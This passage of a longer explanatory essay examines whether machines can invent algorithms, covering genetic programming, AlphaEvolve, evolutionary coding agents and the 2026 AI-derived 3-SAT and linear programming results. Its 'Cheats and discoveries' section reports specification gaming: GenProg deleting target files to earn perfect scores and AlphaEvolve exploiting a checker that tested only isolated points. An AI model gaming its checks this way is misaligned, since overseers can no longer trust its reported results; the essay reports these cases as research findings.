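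The other is a problem on which the remembered program and a newly constructed one would behave differently. Suppose a machine can change a list only by reversing three neighbouring numbers, and someone asks for a program that sorts any list on it. Bubble sort does not work on this machine, because reversing three neighbours swaps the outer two and leaves the middle one in place. The list 2, 1, 3 can become 3, 1, 2 and back again, but never 1, 2, 3. A model that retrieves a sorting method and adapts its wording will produce a program that fails, while one that works from the stated rules can determine that no program will sort every list.

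One such puzzle proves little, since a version of it may be in the training data. A set of new puzzles with restrictions invented after the model was trained would be much better evidence. Yang and colleagues ran a mild version of this test when they required another programming language, which made the original text useless but left the original method usable.

Researchers could also remove an algorithm from the training data, train a new model and see whether it rediscovers the algorithm. If a model trained without mergesort invented it when asked for a fast way to sort, that would be construction, and P-creative in Boden's sense. This would be expensive for a large model, and removing every example would be hard because mergesort appears in lecture notes, exam questions and programmers' casual conversations, as well as in code that doesn't name it.

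## Programs found by search against a score

Unlike a language model, a search that starts from random programs has no training data to recall. A person supplies a scoring function, and the computer keeps the programs that score well and varies them. The best-known method of this kind is genetic programming, which dates from the late 1980s.

### Breeding a sorting program

In *Evolutionary computation has been promising self-programming machines for 60 years*, Kendall (2018) describes how a computer creates a population of random programs, scores them, discards the worst and breeds from the rest. It breeds new programs through crossover, which joins parts of two parents, and mutation, which makes a small random change to one program. Then it scores the new generation and repeats the process, sometimes for millions of generations.

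An invented example is small enough to follow by hand. Each program has three instructions and should put three numbers in order. Instruction A compares the first two numbers and swaps them if the larger comes first. B does the same for the second and third numbers, and C for the first and third. Three different numbers can arrive in six orders, and the score is how many of the six the program sorts. Suppose the computer draws these four programs:

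| Program | Orders sorted |
|---|---|
| AAB | 4 |
| BBA | 4 |
| AAA | 2 |
| CCC | 2 |

Selection keeps AAB and BBA. Crossover cuts both at the same place and exchanges the ends. A cut after the first instruction produces ABA and BAB, which both sort all six orders. A cut after the second produces AAA and BBB, which each sort only two. Mutation could also have succeeded, since three of the six ways to change one instruction in AAB produce a correct program.

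ABA is bubble sort for three numbers, without the redundant comparisons. Nobody gave the search bubble sort, but someone chose the three instructions. Of the 27 possible programs using them, 6 are correct, so random guessing would soon have found one too. Selection becomes useful when correct programs are rare and partly correct ones contain parts worth keeping.

### Koza's reinvented patents

John Koza of Stanford University, one of the main proponents of genetic programming, wanted results that could compete with human engineering, and he measured them against existing US patents. According to *Origin of the Patents*, an MIT Technology Review article from around 2001, he started with about half a million random programs and bred them on a cluster of 1,000 computers. He worked on problems that included analog circuits and controllers. His early successes duplicated or infringed patents filed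 between 1917 and 1974. By the time of the article, he had also matched two patents filed in 2000 or later and was working on four more.

Patented designs must be non-obvious, so these results are fairly good evidence that a search can reach designs that most engineers would have missed. But Koza's test could only identify designs that someone had already invented. When the magazine asked whether his programs had invented anything new, he laughed and said, "I imagine we have done that but we don't know it." His scoring function measured how well a filter worked, not whether it was new, so an expert would have had to examine tens of thousands of surviving designs to find out.

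### Why people did not evolve software

On April 1, 2016, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy joked on social media that Google was laying off programmers because software would now evolve by itself. The joke led him to ask why this wasn't true, and in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) he concluded that nobody had evolved nontrivial software from scratch. In passages quoted in Mind Matters' *Can Computers Evolve to Program Themselves Without Programmers?*, he says that all the "human-competitive" results were really optimizations and that most progress came from using more computing power.

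Yampolskiy attributes the difficulty to the space of working programs, which is very large and has gaps. Evolutionary search works by building on programs that score slightly better than others. This works in the sorting example because a program that sorts four of the six orders is often one change away from a program that sorts all six. In a large program, most single changes break something, and a version that needs one more fix may score no better than one that is nowhere near working.

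A second difficulty is writing the scoring function. Yampolskiy notes that for a complex product, the function might have to be as complex as the software itself, because it has to cover every use. Anyone who wrote such a function would already have done much of the programmer's work. He does not think this is the main obstacle, though, since human programmers also work from incomplete requirements and still finish.

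Faster computers alone were unlikely to solve the problem. Yampolskiy cites an estimate that simulating a billion years of nervous-system evolution in one year would require between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second. The low end is about 10^14 times the speed of Tianhe-2, a leading supercomputer of the 2010s.

Researchers in evolutionary methods made similar admissions. Kendall conceded that neither companies nor home users relied on genetic programming day to day. He blamed researchers for studying simplified problems, such as delivery routes measured in straight lines, and said that evolved programs were often too hard to understand. Soon afterwards, others in the field argued that most of genetic programming's successes had not been automatic programming, and urged colleagues to return to that aim.

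Yampolskiy's claim still seems right about evolution that starts from random programs. Machines now write large programs, such as Anthropic's C compiler, but they do it with language models that learned from human code. Evolutionary search now also uses these models to propose mutations.

### Language models in place of random mutation

Random changes to a program's text usually break it, but a language model can propose changes that make sense. In 2023, DeepMind's FunSearch used millions of samples from a fairly small language model to evolve a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible in a certain kind of grid without any three lying on a line, and better rules for packing items into bins.

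AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, can change whole files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with five steps:

1. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes code that scores any version of it.
2. The system draws a parent and several other programs from its database and puts them into a prompt, together with their scores.
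3. A language model proposes an edit to the parent.
4. The system applies the edit, runs the new program and scores it.
5. The new program and its score go into the database, and the loop returns to step 2.

The model sees several earlier programs at once and can borrow from any of them, though there is no separate crossover step. The database also keeps some variety among programs so that one early success doesn't dominate. When Novikov and colleagues turned evolution off by giving the model the same starting program every time, the results were clearly worse on both problems they tested. A single small model also did worse than a mixture of small and large ones, so both selection and the quality of the proposals contributed to the gains.

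### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices in the ordinary way takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, though it needs more additions. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48, and it works for complex numbers and therefore for ordinary ones too.

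The saving of one multiplication in 49 compounds for larger matrices, because the entries of the 4×4 matrix can themselves be matrices. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the method is used at six nested levels and saves about 12 percent of the multiplications. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, as Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, but nobody could apply those to larger matrices in this way. Among methods that can be extended like this, it was the first improvement in 56 years.

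AlphaEvolve found the 48-step method indirectly, by rewriting a program that searches for such methods. The starting program used a standard technique that begins with random numbers and adjusts them little by little to reduce an error. Over 15 mutations, AlphaEvolve changed how the starting numbers were chosen, added random noise, and penalised values far from a whole or half number. Engineers who train neural networks would recognise several of these tricks. In Boden's terms, then, the search program was largely combinational, but the algorithm it found was historically new.

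### Schedulers, chips and later results

The same loop has improved programs that Google uses every day. One of them decides which machine should run a new job. Let *c* be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* the fraction of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule gives the machine a score of

−(*c* + *m* + *c*/*m* + *m*/*c*),

and the scheduler prefers the highest score. A job that would take half of both gets −3. If it would take 20 percent of the processor capacity and 80 percent of the memory, it gets −5.25. The rule therefore avoids filling a machine's memory while its processors sit idle. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also sped up an operation used in training Google's Gemini models by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent. These models power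 AlphaEvolve itself, although people decided what to optimise and whether to use the result. Its improvement to a chip circuit was less impressive, since other design software independently removed the same unnecessary bits.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a report on the system's first year, lists results from many more fields. A model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing now makes 30 percent fewer mistakes in detecting genetic variants. Circuits for a quantum computer have a tenth of the error of conventionally optimised ones. Google's database Spanner writes 20 percent less redundant data. In November, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush combined teams of agents with formal checking to improve quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes (*Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, 2026).

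Other groups can get comparable results without DeepMind's software. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

Most of these results improve something that already worked. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* advises customers to begin with functionally correct code. So Yampolskiy's word "optimizations" still describes much of this work. Optimization can also produce something new, as it did with the 48-step method, which began as an attempt to make a number smaller.

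### New structure or better settings

A higher score can come from a new idea or just from better-chosen constants. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems and programming contests. They had a language model label every edit and checked a sample by hand. Adjusting constants was the most common kind of edit, though changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score.

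The researchers then took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and changed only the constants, giving an ordinary tuning method 24 tries to find better values. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program equalled or beat the best program from the whole run. The later stages of these runs had apparently done little that a simple tuner couldn't do. The systems also wasted effort, since in a typical run about 30 percent of the lines they added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

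To see how much depended on luck, Pelleriti and colleagues returned to 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score, and gave a model the same prompt ten times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached 76 percent of the original score. The researchers conclude that the gains are broadly reproducible, but the 76 percent figure doesn't quite show that, because the parent program may already have scored that much or more.

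AlphaEvolve was not among the four systems, and its 15 mutations for matrix multiplication included several structural changes. Still, a high score is poor evidence of a new algorithm until someone has read the program.

### How much the people supplied

Novikov and colleagues say that the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve works out "How?". Someone who credits the humans can reply that the scoring function already determines the answer, so the search only makes explicit what the user asked for.

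A scoring function can determine which programs are good without giving anyone a practical way to find them, as the matrix result shows. The goal of using fewer multiplications had been public since Strassen, and mathematicians had worked on it for decades without finding the 48-step method, so stating the goal can't have been most of the work.

People usually supply more than the goal. For the matrix problem, mathematicians had worked out how to turn a multiplication method into a table of numbers that a computer can search. The DeepMind researchers supplied a standard optimisation program and asked the model to favour near-whole numbers. They also rewarded programs that found a good method from many starting points, so the score could reflect smaller improvements.

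The design of the score can matter a lot. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. One was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. They could have scored each arrangement by counting the pairs that touch, but a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster because it gave credit for near misses, as Stimpson's score for sorting did. A score that guides the search this way contributes more to the result than a bare statement of the goal does.

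Georgiev and colleagues also ran something close to a controlled experiment on hints. A set of points is a Nikodym set if every point in the space lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. The aim is to find the smallest such set. In a plane with *q*² points, where *q* is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out only about *q* log *q* points, up to a constant factor. The researchers then told it that leaving out about *q*^(3/2) was possible, without explaining how. It immediately found sets that left out a constant fraction of that number, and eventually found sets that left out the full number. For *q* = 10,201, *q*^(3/2) is about a million, while *q* log *q* is about 94,000.

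The hint contained no method, so the system still produced the construction itself. The hint was valuable because a searcher who knows that a better answer exists has a reason to keep looking. Human mathematicians also benefit from such hints and still get credit for their proofs.

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when a specialist in the problem used it. They say it is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but probably unsuitable for problems that need a deep new insight. Setting up a problem usually took them no more than a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with the system, reports that other experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions.

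The human share of the credit therefore varies by problem. It is small when the score measures success at a goal that experts have long failed to reach, and large when experts have to keep adjusting the score until the search produces what they want. Some credit also belongs to the many programmers who wrote the code from which the language model learned its techniques.

### Cheats and discoveries

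GenProg produced other strange repairs besides the empty list. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target files. One program deleted the files, and because of how the test was written, every program then received a perfect score. When researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever. A search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms put all the atoms in the same place, which the physicists' model wrongly allowed.

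*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also describes surprises that the researchers welcomed. One team wanted a simulated six-legged robot to walk with damaged legs, so they searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't walk without any of its feet touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

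These cases, the cheats as much as the successes, are evidence that the methods came from the search. The researchers had thought the elbow gait impossible, so they can't have supplied it, and nobody told GenProg to delete files.

The elbow gait and the deleted files are also evidence that the search did not supply the standard of success. It found both by the same process of variation and selection, and only people could judge the first a discovery and the second a failure. Boden requires a creative idea to be valuable, and here people alone made that judgement. Each time researchers rewrote the score to close a loophole, they also contributed more to whatever the search found next.

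It can be hard to tell a cheat from a discovery. One team evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best to take one step too many. But one organism got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping after a fixed number. The collection describes this as an elegant solution, though the organism would presumably have stopped too soon on a longer trail.

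Explaining in the prompt what the user wants doesn't always stop a language model from exploiting such loopholes. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit a checker that was meant to confirm that a quantity was positive everywhere but tested it only at separate points.

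## AI algorithms for long-open problems

A program that verifies every line of a formal proof leaves far fewer loopholes than the checker that AlphaEvolve exploited. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm with a formal proof verified in this way. Hundreds of earlier results in computer science had relied on the assumption that no such algorithm could exist.

### 3-SAT and the 1999 hypothesis

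Both algorithms solve a problem called 3-SAT. An instance has *n* variables, each true or false, and a list of rules that each mention at most three variables. The problem is to decide whether some setting of the variables obeys every rule. Dias and Lima (2026) give a small example in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, with three variables, A, B and C, and two rules, "A or B" and "B or C". Five of the eight settings obey both rules, namely the four with B true and the one with only B false. Adding the rule "not A or not B or not C" would exclude the setting in which all three are true and leave four.

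Trying every setting is easy with three variables, but 100 variables have about 10^30 settings. Many problems in chip design and scheduling take this form, so people have worked hard on faster methods. The best ones were much faster than trying every setting, but their running time still grew exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi of the University of California, San Diego, proposed that it always would, which is known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) states the hypothesis as the claim that there is a constant *c* greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with *n* variables requires time 2^(*cn*).

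An algorithm that took 2^(*n*/1000) steps would be a huge improvement, but the hypothesis would still hold with a smaller *c*. To refute it, an algorithm has to divide the *n* in the exponent by something that keeps growing as *n* grows. Computer scientists write such a running time as 2^o(*n*) and call it subexponential.

### Counting solutions with a dial

OpenAI's manuscript contains more than one algorithm, and Dias and Lima explain the easiest one to follow. It counts the settings that obey every rule, so it also determines whether any exist.

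Counting solutions is much easier when the variables fall into groups that share no rules. If 100 variables split into two groups of 50, one can count the solutions of each group separately and multiply the two counts, trying 2 × 2^50 settings instead of 2^100. In hard instances, the rules connect all the variables, as B connects the two rules in the small example.

The algorithm gets around this by changing the rules gradually until they can be separated. For each setting, it first scores every rule 1 if the setting obeys it and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying the scores for each setting and adding up the eight products gives 5, the number of solutions. The algorithm then replaces B in the second rule with the mixture (1 − *T*)B + *T*C, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Raising *T* from 0 to 1 gradually changes B into C.

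The sum of products now depends on *T*. When C is true, the second rule scores 1 whatever the mixture is, so the three settings of A and B that satisfy the first rule contribute 3. When C is false, the second rule scores (1 − *T*)B, so the two settings with B true contribute 1 − *T* each. The total is 3 + 2(1 − *T*) = 5 − 2*T*.

With the dial at 0, this is the original problem. With the dial at 1, the second rule becomes "C or C", which no longer involves B. The variables are then in two separate groups, A and B in one and C in the other, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The total changes linearly with the dial, so its value and slope at 1 determine its value at 0. The slope is −2, so the original problem has five solutions, which the algorithm finds without counting directly in the original problem, where all three variables are connected.

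Large instances need more machinery:

1. A standard procedure called sparsification replaces the formula with many formulas that have few rules each. A variable that still appears often becomes several copies, with extra rules that force the copies to agree.
2. The total is now a curve of high degree, so the algorithm needs its value at several dial positions, along with its slope and higher rates of change there.
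3. No dial position cuts every link. The algorithm therefore lets a rule depend on a few summaries of other groups, such as how many variables in a group are true. It goes through every combination of summary values, since the groups are independent once those are fixed.
4. From all these readings it reconstructs the curve and reads off the value at 0.

Reducing one part of the work increases another. Smaller groups are quicker to count but need more summaries, and fewer dial positions require more rates of change, which take the most computation. Dias and Lima describe the technical heart of the manuscript as a construction that keeps the work for every part well below 2^*n* at once. It splits the variables into about √log *n*/(log log *n*)² groups. That number grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so each group's share of the variables shrinks, and the hypothesis fails because of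 this slow growth.

### A second route to the same bound

An appendix to OpenAI's manuscript improves the running time slightly with a different method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network. This gives the headline bound,

2^O(*n* log log *n*/√log *n*),

where the O stands for an unstated constant factor. Anthropic's algorithm has the same bound. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits the discovery to an internal research version of its Claude model, which also worked by combining tables but did so in its own way.

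*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how the algorithm works. It turns the formula into a network of *K* nodes, with a link between every two nodes and a string of bits on every link. Each node has a table with a number for every combination of strings on its links. The task is to take one number from each table, multiply them, and add up the products over all possible strings. This is hard because the nodes at the two ends of a link must use the same string. The algorithm rewrites the tests for matching strings as a sum of simpler terms, some with minus signs, each of which is quick to calculate in its own order. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the procedure.

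Each level of this procedure squares the number of nodes and, in Anthropic's best version, divides the exponent by √2. This produces the √log *n* in the running time. Suppose the procedure starts with 10 nodes. After two levels it has 10^4 nodes and half the exponent, and after four levels 10^16 nodes and a quarter of it. Dividing the exponent by 10 takes about 10^100 nodes.

### Why nobody will run it

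The manuscript does not give the constant hidden in the O. Dias and Lima therefore calculated how many variables a problem needs before the general bound beats trying every setting, for several possible constants:

| Hidden constant | Number of variables |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 10^32 |
| 3 | about 10^126 |
| 10 | about 10^3517 |

Tracing the constants through OpenAI's proof for formulas with at most a few rules per variable shows that the guaranteed running time beats trying every setting only once the number of variables and rules has more than a billion binary digits. Such a formula would have far more variables and rules than the observable universe has atoms (roughly 10^80).

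Majdoddin compared Anthropic's proved bound with the best existing algorithms, which is a harder test. For counting solutions when there are as many rules as variables, the new algorithm began to outperform them at about 2^33,858 rules. He lowered this threshold to about 2^420, which is still around 10^126. For 3-SAT in general, his estimate of the threshold fell from 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables to 2^(8.6 × 10^9). He also proved that, by his way of estimating the computation required, no algorithm in a class of similar ones, including Anthropic's, can outperform the best existing algorithms for general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. Claude models searched for and developed the proofs in his paper, while he chose the questions and decided which statements to make.

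So the algorithm has no value as software, and if it meets Boden's requirement that a creative idea be valuable, it does so as knowledge. Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that hundreds of other problems have no fast algorithms. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) found that much of this work survives, with slightly weaker conclusions, if it rests instead on a hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. In terms of 3-SAT, Stearns and Hunt's hypothesis is that no algorithm can solve the problem in 2^(*n*^*c*) steps for any fixed *c* below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms come nowhere near that speed, because √log *n* grows more slowly than any power of *n*. Brunner and colleagues contrast their finding with a *Wired* headline that called decades of research "irrelevant".

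### What was new in the algorithm

Most of the techniques in OpenAI's algorithm existed before it. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane developed sparsification. Making copies of a variable that must agree is a textbook technique. Counting through polynomials goes back to Leslie Valiant's work in the 1970s, and mathematicians have reconstructed curves from values and slopes since the nineteenth century. The version that handles general formulas best also uses error-correcting codes, which are well established too.

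Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reportedly called one piece "radically novel". He was probably referring to the construction that makes a tangled formula split into separate parts at many dial positions while keeping the overhead under control. Its ingredients may all have precedents too, but someone who knew every technique in the previous paragraph would still have had to think of the construction.

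The algorithm is a recombination in roughly the sense that Darwin's theory was. It does well on the graded criteria for originality, since it differs from everything published and contradicts an assumption that experts had built on for 27 years. It is also much harder to call obvious than AlphaDev's saving of one instruction.

There is also decent evidence that people did not supply the method. OpenAI asked Williams to lead an outside examination, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who worked without pay and signed no confidentiality agreement. Xu Yue (2026), in *OpenAI Uses AI to Refute a Basic Hypothesis That Supported Computer Science for Nearly 30 Years*, an article in China Science Daily, quotes Impagliazzo as saying that the first version was completely unreadable. The team produced a clearer one before the announcement. Anthropic's page labels its paper as mainly AI-generated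 and says that people understand "some parts" of it. Bafflement alone would prove little, as the Lovelace Test showed, because people can be baffled by nonsense. Here the proof checker had already established that the argument was sound. (OpenAI's formal proof covers a slightly weaker bound, which still refutes the hypothesis.)

### Two discoveries on the same day

Two companies' models refuted the same hypothesis at almost the same time. This might mean that anyone could have found the idea by then, or that one company had heard about the other's work.

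*Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT* (Goenka and Jhanwar, 2026) describes Anthropic's algorithm as independent of OpenAI's, and the differences between the methods support this. OpenAI's manuscript is dated 17 October, nine days before the announcement. Anthropic published a full paper with a formal proof within about a day of the announcement, so its model had probably started work before then.

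But these companies hear rumours about each other's work. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, describes two mathematicians who had worked on a problem for almost a year, making heavy use of Claude and Codex. They had a breakthrough on 15 August 2026, and then heard that OpenAI had heard that Anthropic had solved "a major open problem". When they got in touch, they learned that an OpenAI team was working on a related problem with a similar approach, and had sent its first prompt only in the past few days. A rumour like that can help a lot even though it contains no method, as the hint about Nikodym sets helped AlphaEvolve.

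Even without rumours, two models are less independent than two people who have never met, because they were trained on much of the same literature and can both combine its techniques in the same natural way. Scientific American reports a clearer example from earlier in 2026, when two teams submitted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography on the same day. Both credited the core ideas to the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The match may have come from the model's tendency to produce the same idea rather than from coincidence.

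People also make simultaneous discoveries. Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population, and historians credit them both. If Anthropic's model had no hint, its algorithm is at least P-creative, even though OpenAI's came first.

Within two days of the announcement, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof that gave up some speed to be easier to follow. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) recovers the refutation from another construction with tables of numbers, again with a weaker bound.

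In November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass found an elementary route, meaning one that avoids advanced theory. Their paper is self-contained and 18 pages long, while OpenAI's proof is about 60 pages. Goenka and Jhanwar describe the elementary route as based on information retrieval but have not yet compared it in detail with the two AI algorithms. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reproduces Mazor and Pass's statement on their use of AI. They say that the main ideas were their own, but that they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore candidate constructions, and found it "invaluable" for trying out definitions and proof approaches.

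Mazor and Pass's 18-page elementary proof is strong evidence that the result did not require tools that only a machine could handle. A good theorist could have written it in 2010. It is weaker evidence that the idea was easy to find, because Mazor and Pass knew the answer before they started. Many famous proofs have shrunk to a few pages once the result was known.

These proofs may have gone undiscovered partly because few people were looking for them. Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), published notes from two years before on why he believed two similar conjectures. One is that no algorithm can take much less than *n*² steps to find three numbers that add up to zero in a list of *n* numbers. His grounds were that many people had tried and failed to do better, and that it was just his opinion. He wished for stronger evidence, such as a theorem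 like the one showing that 3-SAT is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Someone who believes a conjecture on such grounds has little reason to spend a year trying to disprove it. A model has no career to risk, and a company can set it to work on disproving a widely believed conjecture for very little money.

This explanation also fits an earlier result, in which an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematical tools the model used were not novel. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said that AIs can try all the known methods and also "play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians without getting overwhelmed".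 Several experts added that a proof of the conjecture would have been much richer than a counterexample, because such proofs usually need new insights that help with other problems.

Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis also required only one construction, an algorithm that experts believed did not exist. Proving the hypothesis would have meant ruling out every possible algorithm, including ones nobody had imagined, and would also have settled the P versus NP problem. These successes may therefore be better evidence of a machine's ability to find constructions than of its ability to find the deepest kind of theory.

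### Linear programming

An algorithm that people had wanted for decades is a better test, because lack of interest can't explain why no one had found it. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released one for linear programming, the problem of maximizing a quantity under constraints that are all simple sums.

Suppose a bakery earns 2 dollars on a loaf and 3 on a cake. It has eight hours of oven time and enough flour for six items. A loaf takes one hour in the oven and a cake takes two. If the bakery makes *x* loaves and *y* cakes, it wants to maximize 2*x* + 3*y* while keeping *x* + *y* at most 6 and *x* + 2*y* at most 8. The allowed combinations form a four-sided region, and the best one is always at a corner. Here it is four loaves and two cakes, which earn 14 dollars.

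With thousands of products, the region has far too many corners to check. The simplex method, which the American mathematician George Dantzig invented in 1947, starts at one corner and keeps moving along an edge to a better one. For the bakery, it might go from baking nothing to baking six loaves, and from there to the best mixture. The method is usually fast, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed cases that force a standard version through exponentially many corners.

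Other methods have avoided this problem since 1979, but the number of arithmetic steps they need depends on how many digits the input has. Changing a price from 3 to 3.000001 can mean more work, even though the bakery makes the same products under the same limits. The number of steps a strongly polynomial algorithm takes has a polynomial limit, such as *n*³, that depends only on the number of variables and constraints. The mathematician Steve Smale put the search for such an algorithm on his 1998 list of problems for the next century.

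In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts describes the algorithm as the solution to one of her field's two big open problems. OpenAI released a solution to the other, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, on the same day. The conjecture held that a reasonably short path along the edges always connects any two corners of a convex, flat-sided region, in any number of dimensions. Gil Kalai, an Israeli mathematician who had worked on the question for decades, gave his account in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026). In 1992, he and Daniel Kleitman had proved that the shortest path can't be very much longer than the conjecture allowed. The AI disproof, which the proof checker Lean has accepted, shows that the shortest path is sometimes longer than the conjecture allowed.

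If some regions have no short path between certain corners, then no rule for choosing edges can make the simplex method fast from every starting point, though people spent years looking for one. A strongly polynomial algorithm therefore had to do something other than choose edges better.

The algorithm is harder to dismiss as unoriginal than the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Optimization researchers believed it might exist, knew it would make its discoverer famous, and had searched for more than forty years without finding it. By that measure, it is about as non-obvious as an algorithm can be. It is less clear how much of it recombines known techniques, since experts have had only days to study it, compared with weeks for the 3-SAT result.

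### Sutton's argument

In June 2026, after AlphaEvolve's first results but before these algorithms, Richard Sutton argued that generative AI trained by supervised learning cannot make discoveries. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, or training by reward. In supervised learning, a system learns from examples that come with the right answers. Training a language model to predict human text is supervised learning because the text itself contains the correct next token.

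Sutton has long held that a machine can build up knowledge only as far as it can check that knowledge for itself, and he defended this view in *Verification, the Key to AI* (2001). Against that background, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. To discover something is to produce an idea that is not in one's examples and to find out that it is right.
2. Supervised learning trains a system to give the answers in its examples.
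3. Nothing in supervised learning lets the system try an idea and learn from what happens.
4. So a system trained only by supervised learning cannot make discoveries.

One reply is that learning to imitate answers can produce abilities that the examples don't contain, as Finzi and colleagues found with the partly hidden table. This weakens the step from the second premise to the conclusion, but new ideas still need to be checked. The program that lists every string also produces new ideas, but it can't tell which ones to keep.

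Another reply is that the checking can happen after training. In FunSearch, the scoring function did all the testing, and the system found new cap sets without changing the language model's parameters. Sutton could answer that the trial and error came from the search, so the search made the discovery. That seems fair, but it narrows his claim a great deal, because hardly anyone who uses generative AI for research now takes a model's first answer without running or checking anything.

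The most direct reply is that current models don't learn by supervised learning alone. They are also trained by reward, which is close to what Sutton recommends. His argument as stated therefore doesn't apply to them, so their discoveries can't refute it.

Even so, the cases of late 2026 rule out the broader argument that generative AI of any kind can only repeat what people have already said. Almost everything written about the Exponential Time Hypothesis treated it as probably true, so a system that could only repeat the literature would have reported the same. The models instead produced algorithms that contradicted the literature, and a proof checker confirmed that the algorithms were correct.

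The same cases are good evidence for Sutton's point about checking. Lean can check whether a model's step is valid without human judgment, and Tsimerman is describing trial and error when he says that AIs play for longer in treacherous waters. It's hard to imagine either model writing a long proof from beginning to end on the first attempt.

Neither company has shown which part of the training mattered. To help settle this, researchers could take a model that had learned only from text, give it a proof checker and a very large number of attempts, and see whether it could refute the hypothesis too. The model's training data would have to stop before October 2026, or it might remember the proof. Yue and colleagues found that models not trained by reward catch up when they get enough attempts, so the model might succeed, although models could solve some problems only after long training by reward.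 Success would count against even the narrow form of the conclusion, unless Sutton again credited the search.

### Who chose the problems

These models worked on problems that generations of researchers had already identified as important. Impagliazzo and Paturi posed the 3-SAT question in 1999, others showed how much depended on it, and by 2026 any list of important open problems in the field would have included it. Linear programming had an equally long record. Choosing a good problem is a large part of what makes a scientist original, and the models didn't have to do it.

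The companies do not always specify the question so precisely. Willison (2026) describes two projects from the summer. In one, OpenAI gave an internal model ten problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade. In the other, Anthropic spent $100,000 having Claude look for weaknesses in cryptography. The prompts included the remark that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". People chose the field and the level of ambition, and Claude had to find a specific weakness worth reporting.

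OpenAI said it had spent less than 2,000 dollars on each of its ten problems, at the prices it charges for an earlier model. As Willison points out, it did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. We can therefore infer little from the ten solutions about how often the model succeeds. The number of failures matters less when judging whether a particular solution is original, just as a mathematician's best theorem is still her own work however many other problems she failed to solve.

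Within a problem, the models did choose what to work on. Anthropic's algorithm reduces 3-SAT to the question about tables on a fully linked network, and Majdoddin found that question interesting enough to study for its own sake. Samuel would have called pursuing it a subsidiary intention, since the question served a goal that people had set. But the question is also new and fruitful, and as far as anyone has reported, the model came up with it.

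## What counts as self-programming

Self-programming requires a running system to produce new working procedures for itself and judge whether to keep them. Writing original programs for other people is not enough, because a system can do that and still work exactly as it did before. FunSearch, for example, found new cap sets without changing the language model that wrote its programs.

Self-modification is a broader term for any change that a running system makes to its own code or parameters. According to the book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), programs that alter their own instructions as they run have a long history. For example, a program can overwrite one of its instructions so that it goes straight to the right one of two routines, instead of testing a condition every time. This is self-modification, but the programmer wrote both routines and decided when to switch.

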